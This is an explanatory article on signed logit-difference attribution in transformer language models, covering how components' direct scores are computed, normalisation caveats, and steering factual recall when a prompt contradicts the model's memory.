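# Signed logit-difference attribution as a way to steer factual recall in transformers

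## How a language model recalls a fact

Signed logit-difference attribution measures how much each internal part of a language model shifts the prediction of the next word toward one answer and away from another. Researchers mainly apply it to factual questions where the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. They can then strengthen, weaken or reverse the parts with the largest effect while the model runs, to try to change the answer. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to work out what computation a trained network performs.

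A typical test prompt is "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The remembered answer, which the model learned in training, is "Warsaw", and the stated answer, which appears in the prompt, is "London". Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, built nearly 63,000 prompts of this form by pairing countries with the wrong capitals.

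### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words usually take one token and rare names take several. "Pietro Mennea", for example, splits into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate to come next. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

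When one compares two candidates, the total cancels:

probability of "Warsaw" ÷ probability of "London" = e^(logit of "Warsaw" − logit of "London")

The logit difference between "Warsaw" and "London" alone determines which word is more likely and by what factor. At zero, they are equally likely. At +1, "Warsaw" is about 2.7 times as likely as "London", and at −1 the ratio is reversed. The difference doesn't show how likely any other word is, so a third word could be more likely than both.

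Between the tokens and the logits, a transformer (the network design behind most current language models) keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. In the smallest GPT-2 the list has 768 entries. It begins as a learned vector for the token itself, and every layer then adds the output of an attention layer, a, and the output of an MLP layer, m:

new x = old x + a + m

The running total x is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer adds its negative.

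Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads working side by side, and a head does its work in three operations. It computes attention weights, one for each position up to and including the current one, which are never negative and add up to 1. It multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a value matrix V. Then it averages the results according to the weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix O, which brings it back to the width of the residual stream. If Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, the head's output at position i is

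hᵢ = O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the (normalised) vector at position j. The weights determine where the head draws information from, and the two matrices determine what it takes and what it adds. In the Poland prompt, a head at the final colon might put most of its weight on "London" and have matrices that turn a token into a higher logit for that same token. Such a head copies. As Elhage and colleagues pointed out, the outputs of the heads in a layer simply add up, so a researcher can split the layer's output exactly into one vector per head.

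An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector scaled by its activation, so the layer's output is also a sum. A component is any part that adds a vector to the residual stream, whether a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

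After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the final vector to a standard size. The unembedding matrix holds one vector for every token, and a token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the normalised final vector. The final vector is the sum of the components' outputs, and dot products distribute over sums. If we treat the rescaling as a fixed number, the logit of "Warsaw" is then a sum of contributions, one from each component. A component's direct score is its contribution to the difference between two such logits.

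### The usual account of recall

Most later work starts from an account of a simpler case, a prompt such as "The capital of Poland is" that contains no false statement. Poland is the subject, "capital of" is the relation, and Warsaw is the attribute. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied about 1,200 such prompts in each of two models, a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion, using only prompts that the model already completed correctly. They concluded that early MLP layers first add many facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation then reaches the last position of the prompt, and attention heads in the upper layers extract the attribute that fits the relation.

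*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) provided early evidence for the enrichment step. It used a technique called causal tracing, which runs the model three times. In the first run, the researchers process the prompt normally and record every internal vector. In the second, they add random noise to the subject's tokens to obscure what the prompt is about. In the third, they repeat the noisy run but restore one recorded vector and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the single vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

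To see what the vector contained, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and counted how many occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the upper-middle layers, nearly half did. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the list included "Indonesia", "Jakarta" and "Palace". Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at this position cut the proportion by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%. This difference is large enough to allow for considerable measurement error, though overlap with Wikipedia is a rough measure of knowledge, and Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the unembedding gives only an approximate reading of vectors from early layers.

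To trace how information moves, they used attention knockout, which sets the attention weights between chosen positions to zero across a band of layers. Preventing the last position from attending to the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Preventing it from attending to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and did so at earlier layers. They based their claim that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject on this difference in layers.

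Newer models show the same order. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) replaced the vector at the last position of one prompt with the vector at the last position of another. In Llama-3-8B, a vector from a prompt asking for the language of France could change the answer to the capital question from "Paris" to "French" from about layer 10. A vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan could change it to "Tokyo" only from about layer 20. Across four models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, the gap was 10 to 16 layers. The country's identity was already available at its own token, where the same kind of swap worked 90% to 100% of the time in early layers. These were all fill-in-the-blank prompts, but the agreement adds some support because the models and the technique both differed from those of 2023.

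To study the extraction step, Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to each attention layer's output at the last position. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer had the model's eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The correct attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads were not merely passing along a finished answer. In 30.2% of these extractions, the researchers found a head whose matrices linked the subject to the attribute even without a prompt. Some factual knowledge therefore seems to be stored in the attention heads as well as in the MLP layers. Nearly a third of the prompts showed no extraction by attention on this test, so the account describes a common pattern with exceptions.

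Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the role of early MLP layers in GPT and Llama models, but found that early attention layers mattered more in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen. Restoring the attention outputs had a large effect, while corrupting them had little. A third test, which set the outputs to zero, resolved this conflict in favour of attention.

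Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) further complicate the account of the enrichment step in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they passed the subject's vector through only a few chosen layers and filled the layers in between with vectors from a different subject (Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel). The layers needed to recall a fact were often not adjacent. For most facts, they also found at least one alternative set of layers that worked, usually deeper and longer. These results make it less likely that switching off a single location would be enough to control an answer.

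Even the extraction step involves several components. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) found that in Pythia-2.8b, an open model made for research, some heads raise the scores of facts about the subject, whatever the question, while others raise the scores of answers of the right kind, such as capitals in general. The right answer scores highest because both kinds of head raise its score.

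### When the prompt disagrees

When the prompt again includes "The capital of Poland is London", the heads at the last position can draw on two sources. Recall from "Poland" raises the logit of "Warsaw", copying from earlier in the prompt raises the logit of "London", and the model adds both contributions into the same sum.

How often a model gives the remembered answer rather than the one stated in the prompt varies a great deal. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model completed every fact correctly without the false statement, but with it the stated answer scored higher than the correct one in 96% of cases. The word "Redefine" can be read as an instruction to copy, so this is unlikely to be a general rate. Yu and colleagues used prompts without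 such a word and found that larger Pythia models (up to 2.8 billion parameters) gave the remembered answer more often than smaller ones. The increase began with the countries that occur most often in the training text.

Prompt wording affects recent models too. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) compared prompts asserting that grass is "definitely" purple with prompts calling the same claim an unverified rumour. On prompts of this type, Qwen2.5-7B followed the false claim 90% of the time when it was stated confidently and 14% of the time when it was called a rumour.

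*Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026) distinguishes this kind of conflict from contradictions between two passages in the same prompt, and from inconsistent answers to rewordings of one question. Answers can also compete when the prompt is true. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studies facts that depend on a date and finds two routes by which the year in a prompt affects the answer. For most queries, the model uses both routes, and their contributions add up.

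Researchers want to be able to push the answer toward either the prompt or the model's memory because neither source is always better. Yu and colleagues explain that the model should use the prompt when it supplies a newer fact than the one the model learned, but that the remembered answer is safer in a prompt injection, where an attacker plants text in the model's input. A control that could only increase reliance on the prompt would help with outdated knowledge but make prompt injection worse.

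### Steering

Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes during a run, but not its weights, the numbers it learned in training. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) contrasts steering with fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and with prompting, which changes the input. Steering lasts only while the researcher keeps intervening, whereas a weight edit persists. For instance, Meng and colleagues altered one matrix in one MLP layer so that the model would place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris, and the model keeps that association in every later run until someone restores the matrix.

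A common form of steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) obtains this vector by comparing average activations on prompts with and without a conflict between sources, and uses it to move answers toward either one. The experiments that grew out of logit-difference attribution more often multiply a component's output by a scaling factor α, where 1 leaves the output unchanged, 0 removes it and a negative value reverses it. Replacing a head's output h with αh is equivalent to adding (α − 1)h to the residual stream at that point, so scaling also adds a vector, along a direction that the model has just computed.

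### Where the method came from

In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT*, which introduced the logit lens. This method applies the unembedding to the residual stream in the middle of the network, as if the model had ended there, to show which tokens score highest. In GPT-2, the top-scoring tokens in the middle layers were often already reasonable guesses. A year later Elhage and colleagues set out the additive view of the transformer, which lets researchers apply the unembedding to one component's output at a time. This is called direct logit attribution.

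*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the comparison of two answers. The researchers studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people and break off just before one of the names should be repeated. In one example, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". The researchers measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. They then traced the difference to individual attention heads. Among the few that stood out in the final layers, three raised it and two consistently lowered it. The two that lowered it surprised the researchers, who could only speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

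## Computing how much each component favours one answer over another

At the last position of the prompt, the final residual stream x is the sum of the embedding (the learned vector for the last token) and the outputs of the attention heads and MLP layers:

x = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Leaving the normalisation step aside for a moment, each logit is the dot product of x with an unembedding vector. Subtracting the logit of "London" from that of "Warsaw" gives

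logit difference = d · x = d · c₁ + d · c₂ + … + d · cₙ

where d is the unembedding vector of "Warsaw" minus that of "London". Each term on the right is one component's direct score. A positive score favours the remembered answer, "Warsaw", and a negative score favours the stated answer, "London".

The logit difference is also the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, or the log-odds of one against the other, as Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. A component with a score of s therefore multiplies the odds of "Warsaw" against "London" by e^s. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that records a model's internal vectors, repeats the experiment with Mary and John on GPT-2 small. One head in layer 10 has a score of about −1.9, so it multiplies the odds of the wrong name against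 the right one by about seven.

Researchers prefer the difference between two logits to a single logit because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A component that added 5 to every logit would raise the logit of "Warsaw" by 5 without making the word more likely. Its direct score would correctly be zero, because the 5s cancel in the difference.

### A worked example

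In an invented model, the residual stream has only three entries and normalisation leaves vectors unchanged. The unembedding vector of "Warsaw" is (2, 0, 1) and that of "London" is (0, 1, 1), so d, the first minus the second, is (2, −1, 0).

| Component | Output | Added to "Warsaw" | Added to "London" | Direct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Head A | (0.9, 0.2, 0) | 1.8 | 0.2 | +1.6 |
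| Head B | (−0.1, 1.5, 0.3) | 0.1 | 1.8 | −1.7 |
| Head C | (0, −0.7, 0) | 0 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| MLP | (0.1, 0.5, 1.0) | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Total | (0.9, 1.5, 2.3) | 4.1 | 3.8 | +0.3 |

The total of +0.3 gives "Warsaw" odds of e^0.3, or about 1.35 to 1, over "London", a split of about 57 to 43 between the two cities. Head A acts as a memory head and head B as a context head, and their scores almost cancel, so smaller contributions determine which city leads. Without head C the total would be −0.4, and "London" would lead by about 60 to 40.

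That last calculation assumes that every other component's output stays the same. But later components take the outputs of earlier ones as input, so removing one component may change what later ones produce. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) splits a head's effect on the logits into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through later layers, and the direct score covers only the direct part.

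### Freezing the normalisation scale

Real models normalise the final residual stream before taking the dot products. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which replaces x with

γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ is the average of the entries of x, σ is their standard deviation, γ and β are vectors learned in training, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Llama and Qwen models use a variant called RMSNorm, which does not subtract the average.

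Most of these operations fit easily into the sum. Subtracting the average from x is the same as subtracting each component's own average from that component. Researchers can multiply γ into the unembedding vectors beforehand, and β only adds a constant to each logit. The division by σ is harder to handle because σ depends on all the components together. The usual solution, which *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) also adopts, is to record σ while the model runs and then treat it as a fixed number. A component's direct score becomes

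scoreᵢ = d · (cᵢ − μᵢ) / σ

where d now includes γ, and μᵢ is the average entry of cᵢ. The scores add up as follows:

logit difference = score₁ + score₂ + … + scoreₙ + bias term

The bias term is the amount that β and any bias in the unembedding step add to the "Warsaw" logit minus the amount they add to the "London" logit. With this term included, the sum is exact because σ is the value the model used in that run.

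The bias term can be large. In GPT-2 small, it favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit in every prompt, according to TransformerLens. The tutorial uses each prompt twice, with the names exchanged, so that the bias cancels in the average. Over its eight prompts, the dot products of the scaled final stream with the difference vectors averaged 3.552, the same as the model's average logit difference. With capitals, a researcher could pair the Poland prompt with one stating that the capital of the United Kingdom is Warsaw. In the second prompt, "London" is the remembered answer and "Warsaw" the stated one, so the bias enters with the opposite sign.

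Freezing σ becomes an approximation only when someone reads a score as the amount by which the logit difference would fall if the component's output were missing from the final sum. Taking out a component also changes σ, and this rescales everything that remains. If the remaining scores all grow or shrink by a factor k, then, leaving the bias term aside,

exact direct effect = logit difference − k × (logit difference − score)

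In the worked example, the scores of the components other than head B add up to 2.0. If removing head B also raised those scores by 10%, they would add up to 2.2, and the exact effect of head B would be 0.3 − 2.2 = −1.9 instead of −1.7.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens. The frozen-scale score differed from the exact direct effect by 49% of the effect's average size (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). They then fine-tuned the model to work with a fixed scale in place of σ, and the error fell to zero.

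The 49% error is for the logit of the correct token alone. By the formula above, the error is (k − 1) times whatever remains after the component is removed, so it grows with the size of the quantity being divided among components. Ortu and colleagues found logits of around 15 for both answers in the last layer of GPT-2 small. A 1% change of scale moves a logit of 15 by 0.15, which is as much as many heads contribute, but it moves a logit difference of 0.3 by only 0.003. The error is therefore probably much smaller for logit differences, at least when the two answers are close. Small scores are less trustworthy when one answer is far ahead. With a logit difference of 3.5, a 2% change of scale moves the difference by 0.07, enough to reverse the sign of a head's score of +0.05.

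Some components act almost entirely through σ. Baroni and colleagues examined three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium, which have large output vectors but affect all logits about equally. Replacing their activations with averages made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect in the version with a fixed scale. Such a neuron has a direct score near zero for any pair of answers, even though it makes the model more or less confident. Apart from the bias term, its effect on σ cannot change which of two answers is ahead, because it only multiplies their logit difference by a positive number.

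Some researchers leave out σ. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) explains that this barely affects how heads rank at a single generation step, since the rescaling is about the same for all of them. It does affect comparisons between steps or prompts, where σ differs.

### Separating heads and neurons

The usual code for an attention layer never computes the output of a single head in the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces a list of 64 numbers, its weighted average of value vectors. The program joins these lists into one list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by the layer's output matrix O. Elhage and colleagues showed that one can instead cut O into 12 slices of 64 columns, multiply each head's list r by its own slice, and add the results:

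O r = O₁r₁ + O₂r₂ + … + O₁₂r₁₂

Each term is a vector of 768 numbers that one head adds to the residual stream. The head's direct score is the dot product of this vector with d, divided by σ. Under LayerNorm, the vector's average is subtracted from it first. Any bias vector that the attention layer adds gets its own score, because it belongs to no particular head. Yu and colleagues used these slices to score all 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b.

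Multiplying the slice by the unembedding vector first, then taking the dot product with the head's short list, gives the same number. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, write the calculation this way for prompts with conflicting instructions. Because a head's list is a sum over positions in the prompt, one can use the same algebra to divide the head's score among the tokens it attends to.

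An MLP layer divides into neurons even more directly, because its output is already a sum over them, plus a bias vector. For a neuron with activation a and output vector w, centred in the same way, the score is

a × (d · w) / σ

The dot product d · w depends only on the weights, so for a given pair of answers, each neuron normally favours the same one, and its activation determines how strongly. In Llama and Qwen models, activations can be strongly negative as well as positive, and a negative activation reverses which answer the neuron favours.

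The MLP in the worked example could consist of two neurons. The first has an activation of 2 and an output vector of (0, 0, 0.5), so it adds (0, 0, 1). This raises both cities' logits by 1.0, so the neuron's score is zero. The second has an activation of 0.5 and an output vector of (0.2, 1, 0), so it adds (0.1, 0.5, 0) and accounts for all of the layer's score of −0.3.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads but nearly 37,000 neurons, so it makes sense to score whole MLP layers first and split only those that matter into neurons. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) does this with transformers that classify elliptic curves, a type of equation from number theory. Across 50 trained models, the second layer's MLP contribution had an average size 7.5 times that of an individual head, and the study then examined that layer's neurons.

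### The procedure

1. Choose the prompts and the two answers to compare in each. Check that each answer is a single token in the form the model would produce. After "A:" this form usually begins with a space, and "Warsaw" with a leading space is a different token from "Warsaw" without one.
2. Run the model once on each prompt. Record every component's output at the last position, along with the scale σ of the final residual stream.
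3. Subtract the unembedding vector of the stated answer from that of the remembered answer, and multiply the result entry by entry by γ. This gives d.
4. Use the slices of each output matrix to separate the attention layers into heads. Separate MLP layers into neurons if necessary.
5. For each component, subtract the average entry of its output if the model uses LayerNorm, divide by σ, and take the dot product with d.
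6. Add up all the scores and the bias term, and compare the total with the model's own logit difference. A mismatch means that something is wrong, such as a missing bias or the wrong token position.
7. Average each component's score over the prompts, and report how much it varies between them.

Scoring every component directly takes one run of the model per prompt, whereas ablation takes a separate run for each component, or 384 runs per prompt for the heads of Pythia-1.4b. Direct scores are therefore a common first step for choosing which components to test further.

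The last step needs some care because similar prompts can give quite different results. In the TransformerLens tutorial, the eight logit differences behind the average of 3.552 ranged from 1.72 (odds of about 6 to 1) to 5.77 (about 320 to 1). The scores of individual heads also vary. Yu and colleagues plotted the scores of all heads on 20 randomly chosen prompts about capitals and found values between −10 and +4.

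An average can also hide a large effect. A head that scores +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half averages zero, as does a head that does nothing. The average absolute score distinguishes these two heads but doesn't show which answer a head favours, so it is useful to report both averages. The standard deviation across prompts is the most informative measure of spread here, and Chughtai and colleagues use it for their error bars. The standard error measures only how precisely the average is known, and it shrinks as prompts are added, however inconsistent the head is.

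### What a positive score can mean

Heads A and C in the worked example both have positive scores, but head A adds 1.8 to the logit for "Warsaw", whereas head C leaves that logit unchanged and subtracts 0.7 from the logit for "London". If another word, such as "Paris", had a logit just below that of "Warsaw", only head A would help "Warsaw" stay ahead of it.

Heads like head C exist in real models. Ortu and colleagues concluded that the heads in GPT-2 small that favour the remembered answer do so mainly by lowering the logit of the stated answer, and a replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), reports the same pattern. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a similar head in a model that fills in Sudoku grids, which lowers the logits of digits already in a column and raises those of digits missing from it. The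 study found this by examining the head's contribution to every candidate digit, because a single difference between two digits would not have shown it.

It therefore helps to report the contributions to the two answers separately, next to the direct score. However, describing a contribution as "raising" or "lowering" an answer requires a reference point, because only differences between logits affect probabilities. Suppose that head C subtracted 0.7 from the logit of every word in the vocabulary except "Warsaw". The probabilities would be the same as if it had added 0.7 to "Warsaw" and left the other logits unchanged, so it would be more natural to say that the head promotes "Warsaw". A common remedy is to subtract the component's average contribution across the vocabulary. Chughtai and colleagues measure contributions to this "mean-centred" logit when they ask whether a component promotes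 the correct answer.

### Choosing the comparison token

The MLP in the example adds more than 1 logit to each city, but most of this cancels in the difference, so its score is only −0.3, the second smallest in absolute size. A researcher who looked only at the direct scores might conclude that the layer hardly matters, but it may be one of the main reasons the model names a city at all.

Comparing "Warsaw" with "the" makes this work visible. Suppose the unembedding vector of "the" is (1, 0, 0). The scores are then +1.0 for the embedding, +0.9 for head A, +0.2 for head B, 0 for head C and +1.1 for the MLP. The MLP's score, which was negative before, is now the largest. Head B's score has also changed sign, and head C's has become zero. The components' outputs are the same in both comparisons, so a score describes a component only in relation to a particular pair of tokens.

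Logit differences can be almost equal even when they concern different choices. For one of the sentences about Mary and John, TransformerLens lists logits of 18.09 for "Mary", 15.38 for "the" and 15.35 for "John". The difference of 2.74 between "Mary" and "John" concerns the choice of the right name, while the difference of 2.71 between "Mary" and "the" concerns the choice of a name over an article.

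Researchers disagree about how much this matters. The tutorial presents the cancellation as an advantage, because subtracting the logit of "John" removes everything that supports names in general and isolates the choice between the two names. Chughtai and colleagues reply that this choice is a legitimate thing to study, but that studying it doesn't explain how the model comes to produce a name at all. The narrow comparison is the right starting point for steering between a remembered and a stated answer, since both are usually of the same kind. But an intervention may also damage the computation that the two answers share, so that the model gives neither, and the logit difference alone would not reveal this.

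Scores for a single token have the opposite problem, because they include support that other words may share. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that forbid the model to use a certain word. Where the word was otherwise very likely, the MLP in layer 27 raised its logit by an average of 12.4 when the model used it anyway and 9.7 when the model obeyed. Attention in the same layer lowered it by 0.8 and 1.2 respectively. The 2.7 difference between the MLP's values is informative, because its contributions were nearly the same for both groups without the prohibition. The 12.4 alone is harder to interpret, because the MLP may also have raised the logits of other words.

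### Opposite sign conventions

Reversing the order of subtraction also changes the sign of every score, but not its size, and papers use different orders. Ortu and colleagues subtract the logit of the remembered answer from that of the stated answer, so positive scores favour the stated one. In the task with Mary and John, Wang and colleagues subtract the wrong name's logit from the right name's, whereas *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, predicts the wrong name's logit minus the right name's.

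Experiments that disable a component can also cause confusion about signs. If a head supports the right answer, replacing its output usually lowers the logit difference, so a positive score goes with a negative change. Wang and colleagues concluded that two heads worked against the right name because replacing the heads' direct contributions raised the logit difference.

Dividing scores by their total can also reverse their signs. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) measures how much two conflicting instructions each contribute to the logit of the next token, then divides each contribution by the sum of the two. The resulting shares had opposite signs in about 26% of conflicts between a system instruction and a user instruction, which means the two instructions moved the logit in opposite directions. The undivided contributions show which instruction raised the logit, but the signs of the shares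 alone do not. For example, contributions of −3 and +1 sum to −2 and give shares of +1.5 and −0.5, so the instruction that lowers the logit has the positive share.

### Answers of several tokens

Each logit corresponds to one token, but many names span several. The simplest solution is to leave those names out. Ortu and colleagues kept only facts whose true and false answers are both single tokens, and *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), which re-examines their work, applies the same restriction. This simplifies the calculation but excludes many rare names, which are often the ones a model recalls least reliably.

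When an answer spans several tokens, researchers usually score it by its first token. This fails when two answers begin with the same token. "Port Moresby" and "Port Louis", the capitals of Papua New Guinea and Mauritius, both begin with "Port". The difference vector d is then zero, and so is every component's score, even if the model gives one city a much higher probability than the other. A less obvious problem is that the first token may be a short fragment that could begin many other words, so a component may raise its logit for reasons unrelated to the answer.

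Scoring the remaining tokens as well is possible but more complicated. Suppose that one answer consists of the tokens a₁ and a₂, and the other of b₁ and b₂. The log-odds between the complete answers are

[logit of a₁ − logit of b₁] + [log-probability of a₂ after a₁ − log-probability of b₂ after b₁]

The first bracket is an ordinary logit difference, which the method can divide into direct scores. The second compares predictions from two runs, one where the text continues with a₁ and one where it continues with b₁. The softmax totals differ between the runs and no longer cancel, so the second bracket is not a simple sum of direct scores.

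How much the first token reveals depends on the task. Zeng and colleagues score only the first token of a reply, which works well when one instruction asks for English and another for French, because a first word like "Je" shows which language the model has chosen. Zeng also uses only the first token, but for conflicts that include prompts asking for at least ten sentences and for fewer than five, where the first word indicates very little about how many sentences will follow.

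Even when a city is a single token, the model may not name it immediately. Yu and colleagues describe scoring each head with one unembedding vector per city, but they judged the model's behaviour by whether the city appeared anywhere in a complete generated sentence. Of Pythia-1.4b's 62,992 answers without any intervention, 7,961 began with "The capital of [country] is". In these answers, the city comes several tokens after the colon, when the model has more text to work from and its heads may attend to different positions. A score calculated at the colon can still indicate which city the model tends towards, but it doesn't measure the step at which the model names one.

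## Which components promote or suppress a factual answer

On factual prompts, direct scores usually show many components that each raise the right answer a little and a few that lower it. Chughtai and colleagues describe the ones that raise it in detail. They studied short prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8b, and measured each component's contribution to the mean-centred logit of the right answer rather than to the logit difference between two answers.

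### Splitting a head's score by source token

Because a head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to, one can divide its contribution to a logit among them. If u is the unembedding vector of the answer and i is the last position, the part that comes from token j is

Aᵢⱼ × u · (O V xⱼ) / σ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight on token j, and O V xⱼ is what the head would add to the residual stream if it attended to that token alone. Replacing u with d splits a direct score between two answers in the same way. Chughtai and colleagues separately added up the parts from the subject's tokens ("The Colosseum") and the parts from the relation's tokens ("is in the country of").

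In "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, head 15 of layer 22 (L22H15) added 1.427 to the logit of "basketball", about 0.40 from the name and 1.03 from the words after it. It added 1.354 to the logit of "games", of which 1.08 came from the words after the name. Those words alone raised "games" slightly more than "basketball", and the contribution from the name reversed that order.

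To classify heads, Chughtai and colleagues averaged the subject's part and the relation's part over all prompts with the same relation. If the subject's part is more than 10 times the relation's part, the head is a subject head for that relation. If the relation's part is more than 10 times the subject's, it is a relation head. All other heads are mixed. They acknowledge that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Because they average separately for each relation, a head can be a subject head for sports and a mixed head for countries.

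Subject heads extract facts from the vector at the subject's last token, even when the question is about something else. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still significantly raises the logit for "basketball". Most extract a narrow range of facts. L22H17 extracts basketball but no other sport, while L17H2 extracts countries and related facts such as cities and currencies. Only a handful are known to attend more to the subject when the question asks for facts they extract, as L17H2 does when the prompt asks for a country or a city.

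Relation heads raise the logits of many answers of the right kind, such as tennis, golf and football after "plays the sport of", and these answers are much the same for every athlete. Replacing the outputs of the top five relation heads with their outputs from a prompt about a different athlete did not make the model perform worse on average. Mixed heads, such as L22H15, act as both subject heads and relation heads.

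The MLP layers at the last position also promote answers of the right kind, and they promote a wider range of them than any single head does. On the prompt "Fact: England has the capital city of", the 50 tokens that the MLP layers together promoted most included "Budapest", "Oslo" and "Warsaw", but not "London".

| Components | What they raise | Share of the right answer's logit | Probability of the right capital without their direct contribution |
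|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about the subject | 18% | 9% |
| Relation heads | Answers of the right kind | 24% | 1% |
| Mixed heads | Both | 27% | 7% |
| MLP layers | Answers of the right kind | 30% | 1% |

The shares are averages over the whole dataset, and they leave out several components that suppress the right answer. The last column covers only the ten prompts about capitals. Chughtai and colleagues report it as a percentage change in loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer. Computing e^(−loss) therefore converts a loss back into a typical probability. With every component in place, the loss was 1.41, or a probability of about 24%. Removing the relation heads' direct contribution raised the loss by 206% to 4.32, or a probability of about 1%.

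### Why no single part is enough

For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", "France" had the highest logit, followed by "Belgium" and then "Paris". "France" leads because it combines support for being a country with support for being connected to the tower. "Belgium" gets only the first kind of support, and "Paris" gets only the second.

Chughtai and colleagues call a model additive when several components each raise the logit of the right answer, those components differ in which other answers they raise, and their sum is highest for the right answer even if some components alone would score another answer higher. Their example is a model that determines whether a number is divisible by 6. It could add 1 to the logit of "true" if the number is even, add 1 if it is a multiple of 3, and always add 1.5 to the logit of "false". "True" then wins only when both conditions hold, although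 no part of the model tests for divisibility by 6.

A single component usually controls only a fraction of an answer's lead, so steering one component may not change the answer. Suppose that "Warsaw" is 3 logits ahead of "London" and that the largest contribution from any head is 1. If nothing else changed, removing that head would leave "Warsaw" 2 logits ahead, or about 7 times as likely. Reversing the head's output would still leave "Warsaw" 1 logit ahead. Changing the answer would take either a more negative scaling factor or changes to several heads at once.

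Subject heads and mixed heads are better targets for switching between two capitals than relation heads and MLP layers. Relation heads and MLP layers raise some cities' logits more than others, but by roughly the same amounts whatever the country, so they contribute little to the part of the Warsaw-London logit difference that depends on the country being Poland. Weakening them would mostly make the model less likely to name a capital at all, which is probably why the probabilities in the table fall so far without them. Strengthening a subject head, though, also raises the facts it promotes most in answer to every question about that subject.

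One head can carry most of the information about the answer when there are only a few possible answers of the same kind. In a December 2023 post, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind examined how Pythia-2.8b recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They took the vector at the last token of each athlete's name, applied the matrices of the subject head L16H20, and compared the result with the unembedding vectors of the three sports. The best match was the right sport for 98% of the athletes.

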